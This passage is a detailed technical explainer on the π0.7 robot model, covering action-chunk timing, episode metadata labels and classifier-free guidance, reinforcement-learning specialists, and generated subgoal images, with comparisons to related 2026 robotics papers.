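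Black and colleagues compared the two versions by fine-tuning π0.6 to make espresso and build boxes. The total delay averaged 108 milliseconds with the training-time version and 135 with the original. Success rates and speed were similar, and both versions were faster than pausing between chunks. In a simulated benchmark with 2,048 trials for each data point, the training-time version did better when the delay was two steps or longer and very slightly worse at shorter delays.

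π0.7's inference takes 38 to 127 milliseconds, or roughly two to six steps at 50 steps per second. That is less than the 12-step delay (240 milliseconds) it trained on. On the UR5e, which runs at 20 steps per second, 12 steps would cover 600 milliseconds. If the program requests a new chunk every 25 steps, half of the old 50-action chunk is left for the robot to execute while it waits.

The inference times leave out some of a robot's delays. When Physical Intelligence measured an earlier model in 2025, the network connection, image resizing and other processing added about 42 milliseconds on a mobile robot and 11 on a static one. Adding 42 milliseconds to π0.7's slowest time gives 169, which is still within the range it trained on. But a poor network connection could push the delay beyond that range. Black and colleagues list as a drawback of the newer version that the range of delays must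 be chosen before training.

Delays within the supported range may slow the robot only slightly. When Physical Intelligence added 200 milliseconds of artificial delay to π0.5 with the original version of real-time chunking, average throughput over six tasks did not change. The version that paused between chunks slowed down considerably. The company ran 10 episodes per task for each condition. There is no published equivalent of this test for π0.7.

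Smooth movement can still be wrong if the scene changes. *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution* (2026) attributes this to the model generating a whole chunk from a single observation. With a delay of six steps and a new request every 25 steps, the last action the robot executes from a chunk is based on camera images about 0.6 seconds old. If the carrot rolls away just after the cameras record it, the gripper may keep moving toward the old position for that long.

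One possible remedy is to delay the final choice until just before the robot acts. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes a system in which a large model prepares several candidate chunks in advance, and a faster process edits them and selects one using the newest observation. π0.7 has no such correction step in Algorithm 1, so it can respond to a change only through its next chunk.

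## How do labels for speed, quality and mistakes make poor episodes useful?

Labels let π0.7 learn from poor episodes without performing poorly, because an operator can ask for the behaviour that goes with good labels. Without labels, a flow-matching model reproduces clean and clumsy movements about as often as each occurs in the data.

Clumsy movements add up in a long task. Suppose folding a shirt takes six grasps, and a third of the recorded grasps are clumsy. If the model reproduces that mix and each grasp is independent, only 9% of shirts would get six clean grasps, since (2/3)⁶ ≈ 0.09. If labels cut the share of the model's grasps that are clumsy to 5%, the figure would rise to 74%.

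Some of the averaging that Ai and colleagues warn about may also happen. A trained network approximates the ideal flow, and π0.7 takes only five steps from noise to a finished chunk, so it could produce a chunk partway between two recorded movements. The paper doesn't measure how often either problem occurs.

### What the labels record

The speed label is the length of the episode in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500. Any episode between 1,750 and 2,250 steps gets the value 2000, which is 40 seconds on a robot that runs at 50 steps per second. Rounding makes the label coarse for short tasks. On the same robot, 6-second and 14-second attempts both get the value 500.

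Human annotators provide the other two labels. They score the whole episode's execution from 1 to 5 and mark the segments in which the robot made a mistake, such as missing a grasp or carrying out the wrong subtask. Ai and colleagues call this annotation coarse and don't publish a scoring guide, so it is unclear what separates a 3 from a 4.

The mistake label applies to a single segment, so a failed episode can still supply segments marked as free of mistakes. If the robot folds both sleeves correctly and then drops the shirt, the mistake label for the sleeve segments is still "false". But those segments also carry the episode's low quality score, so the model still learns to associate them with poor work.

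Speed is ambiguous without the other labels. A short episode may show an efficient operator, or it may have ended early because something broke. If it also has a quality score of 5, it must have been a fast success. Ai and colleagues note, though, that faster episodes often contain fewer mistakes.

The effect of a label on the model's output follows from Bayes' rule. With $m$ for the label, $a$ for the action chunk, $o$ for the observations and $\mathcal{C}$ for the rest of the prompt,

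$$\pi(a \mid o, \mathcal{C}, m) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid o, \mathcal{C})\; p(m \mid o, \mathcal{C}, a)$$

The last factor is the probability that an episode containing this action at this point receives label $m$. Prompting for a score of 5 therefore makes movements that often lead to a 5 more likely and movements that tend to precede a 2 less likely.

The formula also shows a weakness of labelling whole episodes. One fumbled grasp can lower a ten-minute episode to a 3 even if the rest of its actions look just like those in a 5. The label then has little effect except at the moments where good and bad episodes differ. Luck can also affect the label. If a shirt happens to fall open by itself, the robot's actions at the time get credit for it.

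Before π0.7, the company's ordinary π0.6 model already accepted extra text with metadata on how to perform a task, according to *π*0.6*, although the paper doesn't list what that text could contain.

### Settings when the robot runs

For every task, the team set quality to 5, mistake to "false", and speed to the 15th percentile of the episode lengths recorded for that task. With 200 recordings, that is about the length of the 30th shortest. Ai and colleagues don't explain the choice, but asking for the shortest recorded length would be riskier, because the model would have few examples of it and some of those might be aborted attempts.

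Calculating a percentile requires recorded episodes. The paper doesn't say how the team chose an episode length for a task with no recordings, such as loading the air fryer. The team could have used the length from a similar task or estimated one. A poor estimate might lead the robot to move too slowly, or to rush through movements it has never practised.

The speed label also can't reliably produce a pace that is missing from the data, and people tend to move a robot cautiously when they teleoperate it. In *RePace*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) address this by speeding up the recordings before training. Their program divides a demonstration into short windows and works out how the training examples would change at 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original speed. A language model then picks a factor for each window, choosing a lower one where the gripper has to line something up. On three tasks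 with a real robot arm, models trained on the sped-up recordings succeeded at least as often as those trained with competing speed-up methods, and finished faster.

Retiming sets the pace before training, whereas π0.7's speed label lets an operator change it after training. Some of π0.7's fast data came from specialist models trained through practice to work quickly.

### Classifier-free guidance

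Asking for quality 5 shifts the model toward good behaviour, and classifier-free guidance pushes it further. Researchers developed the technique for image generators, where it makes a picture match its caption more closely. At each flow-matching step, π0.7 makes one prediction with the metadata and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them. Ai and colleagues write the combined direction as

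$$\nabla_a \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \mathcal{C}) + \beta\big(\nabla_a \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \mathcal{C}) - \nabla_a \log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \mathcal{C}^{\text{uncond}})\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the full prompt and $\mathcal{C}^{\text{uncond}}$ is the same prompt without the metadata. Each gradient is the direction in which to change the action chunk to make it more probable under that prompt. The weight $\beta$ sets how far to exaggerate, and the team used values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2. Following this direction amounts, at least approximately, to sampling from a sharpened distribution:

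$$\hat{\pi}(a) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(a \mid o, \mathcal{C})\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid o, \mathcal{C})}{\pi_\theta(a \mid o, \mathcal{C}^{\text{uncond}})}\right)^{\beta}$$

In an invented example, a grasp is either clean or clumsy. The model grasps cleanly 40% of the time without labels and 80% of the time with "quality 5". The label therefore doubles the probability of a clean grasp and cuts the probability of a clumsy one to a third, from 60% to 20%. With a weight of 1.7, the clean grasp gets a score of 0.8 × 2^1.7 ≈ 2.60 and the clumsy one 0.2 × (1/3)^1.7 ≈ 0.03. Dividing each score by their sum gives the clean grasp a probability of about 99%.

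The team puts both versions of the prompt into one input sequence and keeps them from influencing each other. The network processes them together, so the two predictions needn't take twice as long as one.

Guidance exaggerates whatever sets highly rated episodes apart, including habits that have nothing to do with quality. If the best operators happen to lift the cloth unusually high, a strongly guided robot may lift it higher still. *π\*0.6* reports a related problem. High guidance weights pushed movements toward the edge of what the model had learned and could make them overly aggressive, so the team kept to weights between about 1.5 and 2.5.

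That range can't be used unchanged in both formulas, because the one in *π\*0.6* starts from the prediction without the label, while the one in the π0.7 paper starts from the prediction with it. A weight of 1.7 in the π0.7 formula is equivalent to 2.7 in the *π\*0.6* formula. The table applies both formulas to the invented example.

| Weight | Clean grasps, π0.7 formula | Clean grasps, π\*0.6 formula |
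|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 98% | 87% |
| 1.7 | 99% | 93% |
| 2.2 | 99.5% | 97% |

On the earlier paper's scale, π0.7's three weights would be 2.3, 2.7 and 3.2, and two of them would exceed the range that paper recommends. π0.7 may tolerate stronger guidance. It is also possible that the company's code uses the older formula and the π0.7 paper prints a different one, since the π0.7 paper calls its weights "moderate".

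### How practice produced the specialists

Much of the high-quality autonomous data came from π\*0.6, the model Physical Intelligence trained with a reinforcement-learning method called Recap. The company first trained a general version of π\*0.6 on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then made a separate specialist for each job, using the following procedure:

1. Fine-tune the general model on demonstrations of the job.
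2. Let the robot attempt the job many times. People record whether each attempt succeeded, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
3. Train a second network, the value function, to predict how many time steps remain until the job is done.
4. Use its predictions to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected.
5. Starting again from the general model, fine-tune a new version of the specialist on all the recordings of the job with these labels, then have the robot practise with it.

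The value function makes it possible to judge a single second of movement. In Recap, each time step costs one point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty, so the value $V$ of a situation is minus the number of steps the robot is expected to need. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with that expectation:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

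where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, and $N$ is 50 during practice on a job. Suppose the network predicts 1,000 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it had dropped the shirt and the prediction had risen to 1,300, the advantage would have been −350. (The team rescaled the values to lie between −1 and 0, which changes the units but not the idea.)

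The training program turns this number into a line of text in the prompt, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The team usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from each round of practice counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, only about 10% counted, because training on good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow model. Actions by a human who had taken over from the robot always counted as positive. When the finished specialist runs, its prompt contains the positive label, so the value function is no longer needed.

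Practice on the robots more than doubled throughput for espresso and varied laundry, compared with a specialist that had learned only from demonstrations. It also roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates passed 90% on every job except varied laundry. In a stricter test, which required a T-shirt's collar to end up centred and facing up, the robot reached 97% success after two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections.

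This took a lot of robot time. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 autonomous attempts in each of two rounds. For boxes, each round included 600 autonomous attempts and another 360 with human interventions. Computing was a smaller obstacle, since the average round of fine-tuning took about 200 hours on a single H100 processor, according to the later conference version of *π*0.6*.

Recap also includes an early comparison of labelling poor data with largely ignoring it. On T-shirts and shorts, the team trained a competing model with advantage-weighted regression, which gives good actions more weight in training and poor ones very little. This model succeeded reasonably often but worked much more slowly than the specialist trained with labels. However, it started from the ordinary π0.6, whereas the specialist started from a model that had already trained with advantage labels, so labelling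 may not explain the whole difference.

### How the specialists' skill reached π0.7

π0.7 learned from the recordings of this practice. Its prompt has no advantage field, and the paper describes no value function for it. The three metadata labels do a similar job more crudely. A specialist's early attempts include slow and failed ones, which get long lengths or low scores. Its later attempts tend to be fast and clean. When an operator asks π0.7 for a short episode of quality 5 without mistakes, the recordings that fit best are often those of a well-practised specialist.

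This could also explain how π0.7 can be faster than its teachers. If a specialist takes between 60 and 100 seconds to fold a shirt, running it again gives a similar spread of times. π0.7 can aim for the fast end of that spread every time. Ai and colleagues offer a different explanation, which could also be true. They suggest that poorer data covers a wider range of situations and so makes the model more robust.

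### Does π0.7 match the specialists?

The team tested one π0.7 model, without fine-tuning, against specialists for each job.

| Task | Specialist | Result for π0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts; making espresso | π\*0.6 | Similar success rate and throughput |
| Folding a button-up shirt; building boxes | π\*0.6 | Similar success rate, higher throughput |
| Making a sandwich; turning a shirt right side out; driving through a door; slicing zucchini; peeling vegetables; replacing a trash bag | π0.6, fine-tuned for each task | Close to the specialist's task progress |
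| Tasks that require memory | π0.6 with memory, fine-tuned for each task | Similar or better |

Physical Intelligence trained the laundry specialist on 11 types of clothing but measured it on button-up shirts, one of the hardest types, to keep the results comparable between runs. The charts in the announcement by Ai and colleagues scale throughput so that the specialist equals 1, so they don't show how many shirts or coffees the robot finishes per hour.

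Throughput depends on both success rate and speed. A robot that succeeds in 90% of its attempts and takes 100 seconds for each produces about 32 successes per hour. If it cuts the time to 80 seconds at the same success rate, it produces about 40. π0.7's advantage in throughput over the specialists on the button-up shirt and the boxes comes from speed, since the company reports the same success rates for π0.7 and the specialists on these tasks.

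This is a strong result for a single general model, particularly because earlier models of this type usually needed fine-tuning to do such jobs well. But π0.7 was trained on the π\*0.6 specialists' attempts, so the result doesn't show that a company could skip the specialists' practice.

The scoring could also miss differences between models. The earlier study required the robot to fold the box, stick on a label and place the box in a crate, and the specialist still had particular trouble with the last step. The π0.7 test required only a correctly folded box without major damage. The other dexterous tasks were scored by task progress, which gives points for partial work. In the zucchini test, the robot earns one point each for picking up the knife, cutting the zucchini into thin slices and putting the knife back, so a robot that handles the knife safely but cuts badly can still score 67%.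 Two models with the same task progress could therefore complete the whole task in quite different shares of their attempts.

π0.7's good results on the memory tasks more likely come from its image history, taken from the MEM system, than from metadata. These tasks require the robot to keep track of what it has already seen.

### Removing the labels or the autonomous episodes

To test what the labels contribute, the team trained a version of π0.7 without metadata and ran it on the four tasks from the π\*0.6 study. It did significantly worse than the full model on all of them. The gap was largest in throughput, as it was for the version trained without autonomous evaluation episodes. The throughput result fits the idea that a model trained without labels reproduces slow attempts along with fast ones, even when most attempts succeed.

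Ai and colleagues conclude that autonomous data "combined with rich metadata" is critical to π0.7's performance. The two experiments show that the data and the labels each help when the other is present. They don't show whether autonomous data would harm a model trained without labels, because the team reports no version that lacks both. If a version without either performed better than the one that lacked only the labels, there would be much stronger evidence that labels protect the model against bad data.

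Part of the gap may come from guidance, which amplifies the effect of the metadata. A model without metadata has neither the labels nor this amplification. The paper reports no test of π0.7 with labels but without guidance, although one would be easy to run because it requires no new training.

Neither experiment isolates the failures, since the version without autonomous evaluation episodes lost the specialists' excellent runs along with the botched ones.

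### The laundry data-quality experiment

A third experiment tests more directly whether poor data helps. The team ranked the human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and fold quality. It then trained eight models from scratch, two each on the best 30%, the best 50%, the best 80% and all of the data. One model in each pair was trained with metadata and the other without.

When episodes were labelled for speed, quality and mistakes, the model kept improving as the team added more data, even though the average quality of the data fell. Without the labels, more data could make the model worse. So even the last and worst fifth of the demonstrations helped the model trained with labels, which is the most direct evidence that labels make poor episodes useful.

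A bad demonstration could plausibly help for several reasons. Much of a poor episode is still competent movement, and even a botched fold shows the model how cloth behaves. Slow episodes often contain recoveries from mistakes, which fast, flawless episodes lack. The model also learns what a quality label of 5 means by seeing both good and bad folds.

The unlabelled model trained on the best 30% is an example of filtering, the usual alternative to labels. A developer choosing between the two methods would want to know how much better the labelled model trained on all the data performs than the best of the four unlabelled models. Ai and colleagues describe the trends but don't give this figure.

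The experiment covers one task and uses only human demonstrations, so it doesn't test the autonomous failures that π0.7 also trained on. Those may be less useful than clumsy human demonstrations, because a person who fumbles usually recovers and finishes the job. The paper reports one model for each condition, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the pattern, though a steady rise over four amounts of data is less likely to be due to chance than a difference in a single comparison.

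### An independent test of quality labels

In October 2026, researchers outside the company published a broader comparison. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether quality labels work better than other ways of handling demonstrations of uneven quality. The researchers used three models, π0.5, SmolVLA and X-VLA, and 5,000 demonstrations, about 35 hours' worth, that people recorded by controlling a simulated robot arm.

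Because the demonstrations came from a simulator, the team could calculate quality from the recorded positions of the arm and the objects. A moment counted as productive if the next ten frames brought the task closer to completion. In the version that gave the most consistent gains, moving the gripper toward an object also counted as progress. Each episode's score was its share of productive moments, and the team sorted the episodes by score into five equal groups, numbered 1 to 5. The scores agreed moderately with human judgment (rank correlation 0.53 over 50 episodes).

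The researchers then compared four ways of training on the same demonstrations:

- Plain imitation treats all the data alike.
- Weighting lets productive moments count for more.
- Filtering keeps the better half of the data and repeats it, so that the model gets the same amount of training.
- Conditioning keeps everything and adds a quality tag to the instruction, a method Yan and colleagues took from π0.7.

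After this first phase, they fine-tuned every model on 354 demonstrations of 24 target tasks and ran 1,200 simulated trials for each configuration. The table compares plain imitation with conditioning on episode labels. The last column shows the average gain and its standard deviation when the comparison was repeated over three training runs.

| Model | Success, plain imitation | Success, quality labels | Relative gain | Average gain over three runs |
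|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% | 1% | 4% ± 6% |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% | 74% | 23% ± 45% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% | 8% | 6% ± 5% |

The 74% gain is large because SmolVLA started so low. It amounts to fewer than four extra successes per hundred trials, and the average gain over three runs was much smaller. The labelled model did better in six of the nine pairs of training runs, did worse in two and tied in one. On X-VLA, filtering worked better than labels in all four settings where Yan and colleagues compared the two directly.

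π0.5 was also tested on ten tasks with a real robot arm. Training on simulated demonstrations raised its success rate from 9.6% to 31.7%. Adding quality labels raised it only to 32.5%, which is two more successes in 240 trials.

When the researchers fine-tuned X-VLA with the tag and then left it out of the prompt, success improved in all three training runs. This casts some doubt on the usual account of how labels work. If a model learns what good behaviour looks like and then produces it on request, removing the request should lower success. For X-VLA, labels may help by shaping what the model learns during training, with the request for a 5 adding nothing.

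The benchmark's main runs also support π0.7's design, since conditioning worked better with episode labels than with labels for short chunks in five of six comparisons. Labels for shorter spans, like those Recap gives to individual seconds of movement, sound more informative than one score for a whole episode, but Yan and colleagues suggest that a constant label helps the model recognize an overall way of working. However, over three training runs, π0.5 did slightly better with chunk labels.

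These findings don't contradict Physical Intelligence's results, because the benchmark tested labels under less favourable conditions. It used a single quality tag, with no speed or mistake labels and no guidance. Its data came only from human operators, so it lacked the wide range in quality between a practised specialist's run and a failed autonomous one. Every model was fine-tuned on new demonstrations before the test, which can erase differences from the first training phase, whereas π0.7 was tested without this step. The dataset was also small. π0.5 did worse with labels than without them at 1,000 and 2,500 demonstrations and slightly better only at 5,000, although the other two models showed no such pattern.

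The benchmark results make it risky to assume that labels generally work better than filtering. π0.7 still needs to be compared with a version trained without labels on only the good autonomous episodes. If that version matched the full model on the espresso and box tasks, the specialists' best runs would explain most of π0.7's dexterity, and the failed episodes would have contributed little.

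## How do generated pictures of the next step guide the robot?

Text instructions leave out details such as how to grip a fridge handle. A person could spell some of them out, but others are much easier to show than to describe, such as the look of a cleanly folded T-shirt, an example Ai and colleagues mention. Subgoal images can show these details. No camera has recorded the desired scene yet, so a separate image generator has to generate the image.

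### What each camera view specifies

The subgoal image for the front camera is usually best for showing what should happen to objects, for example that the fridge door should be open. The wrist views are better for specifying where the fingers should go, because they show the grippers up close. In the front view, the arm might completely hide the door handle.

The generator draws the end of the current step, so the picture can specify a grasp only if the grasp is visible at that moment. If recordings of "open the fridge door" end with the gripper still on the handle, the wrist view shows the grasp. If they end after the gripper has let go, the picture shows an open door and an empty gripper, and π0.7 has to choose a grip by itself. A finer step, such as "grasp the fridge handle", would avoid the problem.

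### The world model

The image generator, or world model, started out as BAGEL, an existing model that generates and edits images. It takes the current images from the three cameras, the subtask instruction and the episode metadata, and generates one new image per camera. Because the metadata is one of its inputs, a request for quality 5 can affect the generated images as well as the robot's movements.

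BAGEL has two halves of 7 billion parameters each. One half processes an encoding of the camera images that captures what they show, such as which object is the peeler. The other half uses a more detailed encoding of the same images to generate the new ones. The added detail helps it change the gripper's position while keeping the rest of the kitchen the same.

The team trained the world model with flow matching, the method that also trains π0.7's action expert, but with images in place of movements:

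$$\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_g}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFM}}\big(\mathbf{g}_t^{\star},\; g_\psi(\mathbf{o}_t, \hat{\ell}_t, m)\big)\big]$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the world model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}_g$ for its training segments and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CFM}}$ for the flow-matching error. The inputs are the observations $\mathbf{o}_t$, the subtask instruction $\hat{\ell}_t$ and the metadata $m$. The target $\mathbf{g}_t^{\star}$ is the set of real images from the end of the segment. In a three-second recording of "pick up the peeler", every moment has the same target, the final frame, which shows the peeler in the gripper. The paper prints "max" instead of "min", presumably by mistake, since training should reduce the flow-matching error.

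The team added open-source image-editing and video datasets to the well-labelled robot recordings and human video so that the model would keep its general knowledge.

That knowledge can reach the robot because the pictures split the problem in two. With $g$ for the subgoal images and $a$ for the action chunk,

$$p(a \mid o, \hat{\ell}) = \int p(g \mid o, \hat{\ell})\; p(a \mid o, \hat{\ell}, g)\, dg$$

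The first factor concerns what the scene should look like next. A model can learn it from any video with a description, even if the video contains no robot commands. The second factor concerns which movements lead to that scene, and learning it takes robot data. Suppose the robot recordings contain no whisks. A generator that has seen whisks on the web can still draw the gripper around one, and π0.7 then only has to move the gripper to the place in the picture. (In practice, the system draws one set of pictures instead of averaging over all possible ones.)

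According to Ai and colleagues, generated pictures improved π0.7's results on unusual and reversed instructions, on shirt folding with the UR5e and on coached kitchen tasks. On short unfamiliar tasks, such as spinning a desk fan, π0.7 did about equally well with and without the pictures. The team didn't test a world model without web pretraining or human video, so it is unclear how much either contributed to the improvement.

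### How π0.7 learns to use the pictures

During training, the subgoal images are real frames from later in the same recording. In 25% of cases they come from the end of the segment, which is the moment the world model draws. In the other 75% they come from a random moment up to four seconds ahead. This variety prepares π0.7 for goals at different distances. When the world model delivers a new picture, the robot may be several seconds away from the pictured scene, but shortly before it finishes the step it is almost there.

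A future frame makes the prediction much easier, so the team put subgoal images in only a quarter of the examples. With such an image, the model has to find the movement that leads from the current picture to the future one, which Ai and colleagues call an "inverse dynamics" problem. If the wrist view shows the fingers around the top of the handle half a second from now, few movements could lead there. On a robot that runs at 50 steps per second, a quarter of the randomly chosen frames come from within the one second of movement that the model has to predict.

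Real frames always show exactly where the recorded movement led, whereas a generated picture may have a smeared gripper or a cup in the wrong place. A model trained only on real frames could come to rely on details that the world model gets wrong. The team therefore used the world model to generate a large number of subgoal images and built extra training examples around them. The paper doesn't give these examples' share of the total.

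In these extra examples, the generated picture may not match the recorded movements. For instance, the operator may have gripped the top of the handle while the world model draws a grip near the bottom. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, encountered this problem with a different kind of robot model. When they trained its action network on generated futures instead of recorded ones, the training error stayed substantially higher. Mismatched examples probably teach a model to rely less on its pictures, which would protect π0.7 against bad pictures but also make good ones less useful. The real frames have the opposite effect, and the π0.7 paper has no experiment that shows which effect is stronger.

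### What the pictures cost

The world model builds each set of pictures from noise in 25 steps of about 50 milliseconds, for a total of 1.25 seconds. Each step processes a sequence of nearly 10,000 tokens. To reach this speed, the team split the model across four H100 processors, reduced the precision of its largest calculations to 8 bits and used a faster version of the attention operation. π0.7 itself needs only one H100, so generating the pictures increases the hardware required about fivefold. The world model starts a new set four seconds after finishing the last one, so its four processors are busy about a quarter of the time, or more if the subtask changes often.

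Smaller generators can need much less compute. *ForeAct* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a generator built from a 1.6-billion-parameter image model. It produces one picture in eight steps, in 0.33 seconds on a single H100. But it generates only the head camera's view, so it can't provide the close-up wrist views that π0.7 receives.

### Earlier robots that followed generated pictures

π0.7's use of subgoal images goes back to a method called SuSIE, which Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023) presented in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*. They took InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits photos according to written instructions, and fine-tuned it on 45,000 labelled robot recordings and about 75,000 clips of people handling objects. Given a camera image and an instruction, it drew the scene a short time later. A separate network then moved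 the arm toward that scene without ever receiving the text. Three of the researchers, Kevin Black, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, later worked on π0.7, which uses the same four-second interval between pictures.

One of SuSIE's tests involved a plastic bell pepper that was light, smooth and almost as wide as the gripper. SuSIE put it in the right container in 50% of attempts. RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter model trained on far more robot data, never succeeded. A version of SuSIE's arm controller that received a real photo of the finished task succeeded in 5% of attempts. The photo made the goal clear, so the difference must come from the intermediate pictures, which showed the arm how to reach it. In the two easier scenes, the photo worked nearly as well as the generated pictures.

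SuSIE also supports the claim that knowledge from the web and human video can reach a robot through pictures. When the researchers trained the generator without the human video, success fell from 50% to 30% with the bell pepper and from 88% to 80% in another unfamiliar scene. When they started from random parameters instead of InstructPix2Pix, the pictures were consistently poor.

π0.7 differs from SuSIE in several ways. It receives the text along with the pictures, and it gets three views instead of one. SuSIE's generator also drew scenes a roughly constant time ahead, so it often showed the arm in the middle of a grasp, whereas π0.7's world model always aims for the end of the step.

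*CoT-VLA* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model with 7 billion parameters to generate a subgoal image and then predict ten actions to reach it. The robot has to wait for each image, which made the model about seven times slower on average. π0.7 avoids the wait by running the world model separately, but as a result it works with older images.

### Wrong and outdated pictures

Ai and colleagues report no test with deliberately wrong or outdated pictures, and they don't say how often the world model generates a bad one. The gains in their experiments show only that the pictures helped more than they hurt in those tasks.

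Errors in the background of a generated picture may do little harm. Black and colleagues found that SuSIE's controller still worked well when the generator invented background objects, which suggests that it relied mainly on the gripper and the target object. Errors involving the target are more serious. When Zhang and colleagues asked ordinary image-editing models to show a robot putting a carrot on a plate, two of them added a new carrot to the plate instead of showing the robot moving the existing one. A robot that followed such a picture might move an empty gripper to the plate. Training on robot data makes these errors much rarer but doesn't eliminate them. People checked 50 pictures of unfamiliar scenes from ForeAct's own generator and judged that six didn't show the right next step.

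Zhao and colleagues tested how much poor pictures hurt CoT-VLA's performance by giving it two unfamiliar tasks, each with five attempts using generated pictures and five using real pictures from a demonstration. The real pictures raised the number of successes from one to three on the first task and from zero to two on the second. These numbers are tiny, but a gain on both tasks suggests that picture quality limited the robot's performance. Half the attempts with real pictures still failed, so it wasn't the only obstacle. A similar experiment would be easy to run with π0.7, because it already accepts real images.

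A picture can also be plausible but unhelpful. *Completion Aware Guidance for World Action Models* (2026) describes robot models that predict a realistic future in which the decisive change never happens. For example, a predicted video might show a gripper pushing a drawer that never quite closes. The paper also notes that even when a subgoal image is correct, the robot may not reach the state it shows. SuSIE had this limitation too, because its generator had no information about what the arm controller could do.

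Outdated subgoal images are a particular risk for π0.7. A set takes 1.25 seconds to generate and stays in use for four seconds until the timer triggers the next set, plus another 1.25 seconds while that one is generated. By then, the camera images it was generated from are 6.5 seconds old. If someone moves the carrot in the meantime, the cameras show it in one place and the subgoal images in another. Moving the carrot doesn't trigger new subgoal images early, as a new subtask instruction would.

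Little in π0.7's training prepares it for a conflict between the pictures and the cameras. The real future frames always agree with the recorded movements, so the model can learn to rely on the cameras over the pictures only from the generated examples. Updating the pictures more often would help, and the world model is idle most of the time. Black and colleagues suggested the same for SuSIE, whose pictures they updated less often to save computing. Even with continuous updates, π0.7's pictures would lag the cameras by up to 2.5 seconds.

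### Do robots need to generate the future at all?

Much of the debate in 2026 concerned world action models, which are robot models built on video generators. They learn to predict both how the scene will change and how the robot should move. Many generate a short video of the future before each action chunk, which is slow. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) asked whether the benefit comes from generating video while the robot is running or from learning to predict video during training.

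To find out, the researchers trained a model on both video and actions but had it skip generating video when controlling the robot. They compared it with two versions that generated video of the future, one alongside the actions and one before them. All three performed about equally well on simulated tasks. When the researchers removed video prediction from training, success fell from 91.8% to 83.8% on RoboTwin, a set of more than 50 two-armed tasks, and dropped to 10% on a real towel-folding task. The model that skipped video took 190 milliseconds of computing time per chunk, compared with 810 for the version that generated video first.

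Kapoor and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2026 with tasks and environments not in the training data, and got a very different result. The table gives success rates from both papers.

| Test | Source | No generated future | Generated future |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, simulated | Yuan and colleagues | 91.8% | 90.6% and 91.3% |
| LIBERO, simulated | Yuan and colleagues | 97.6% | 98.5% and 98.0% |
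| LIBERO, simulated | Kapoor and colleagues | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| LIBERO with altered objects, positions, wording or tasks | Kapoor and colleagues | 44.5% | 51.6% |
| New environments, simulated | Kapoor and colleagues | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| New environments, real robot | Kapoor and colleagues | 13.3% | 80.0% |

In both papers, generating pictures of the future makes almost no difference on familiar tasks, but it makes a larger difference as the tests move away from the training data. The real-robot result comes from 60 attempts per model, but a difference of 67 percentage points is far too large to be chance.

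The gap probably overstates the value of generated futures, though. Kapoor and colleagues also ran π0.5, which generates no pictures of the future, in the simulated new environments, and it succeeded in 65% of attempts. The lack of pictures therefore can't be the whole reason the Fast-WAM design succeeded in only 9.2%. π0.5 had much broader robot training, which may partly make up for having no pictures.

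ForeAct is closer to π0.7, because it also gives a VLA pictures from a separate generator. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on 370 recordings and tested it on 11 real tasks. They scored it by the share of grasps and placements it completed, with deductions for unwanted actions. π0 scored 46.5% by itself, 57.1% when another model broke the task into written steps, and 87.4% when it also received a picture for each step. In one task, the robot had to pick a named tool out of five. It scored 20% with the tool's name, 46.8% with a description of the tool's position, such as "bottom right", and 93.4% with the full ForeAct system. Much of the difficulty was evidently in matching the name to the right object, which is already done when the robot receives a picture. Part of the gain may come from extra data, because the generator had been trained on 1.16 million segments from other robot datasets.

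The robot may get most of this benefit without a finished picture. In flow matching, each sample of starting noise leads to one particular future, normally after many steps. Kapoor and colleagues trained a video model to go from noise to a future in a single step, and gave the action network the internal activations from this step instead of a finished video. Their model succeeded in 85% of the real-robot attempts, about the same as the version that generates the full future, and needed roughly a sixth of the computing time. This suggests that the action network mainly needs information about which of several possible futures to aim for, and doesn't need a sharp image.

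Other groups have tried different shortcuts. *ImageWAM* (2026) replaces the video with a single edited frame, and *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) predicts a compact code for the coming movements. Like π0.7, *PRIME W0* (2026), published six months later, feeds generated subgoal images to a robot model while it runs.

The argument for running a robot without generating pictures of the future doesn't transfer directly to π0.7. Fast-WAM works without them because the network that controls the robot has itself learned to predict video. In π0.7, that knowledge is in a separate world model, and switching it off removes most of what it could contribute. π0.7's results with and without generated pictures come from the same trained model, so they show what the pictures add while the robot is running. The team would have to train a version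 of π0.7 without subgoal images to find out whether those images also improved the training.

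## How well does π0.7 follow plain-language instructions?

In its maker's tests, π0.7 followed instructions significantly better than π0.5 and π0.6, even when the instructions went against the usual behaviour in its training data. Ai and colleagues show the results as bar charts without percentages, so the size of the improvement is hard to state. Other researchers found in 2026 that changing a single word can make related models fail, but they did not test π0.7.

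### Why robot models ignore instructions

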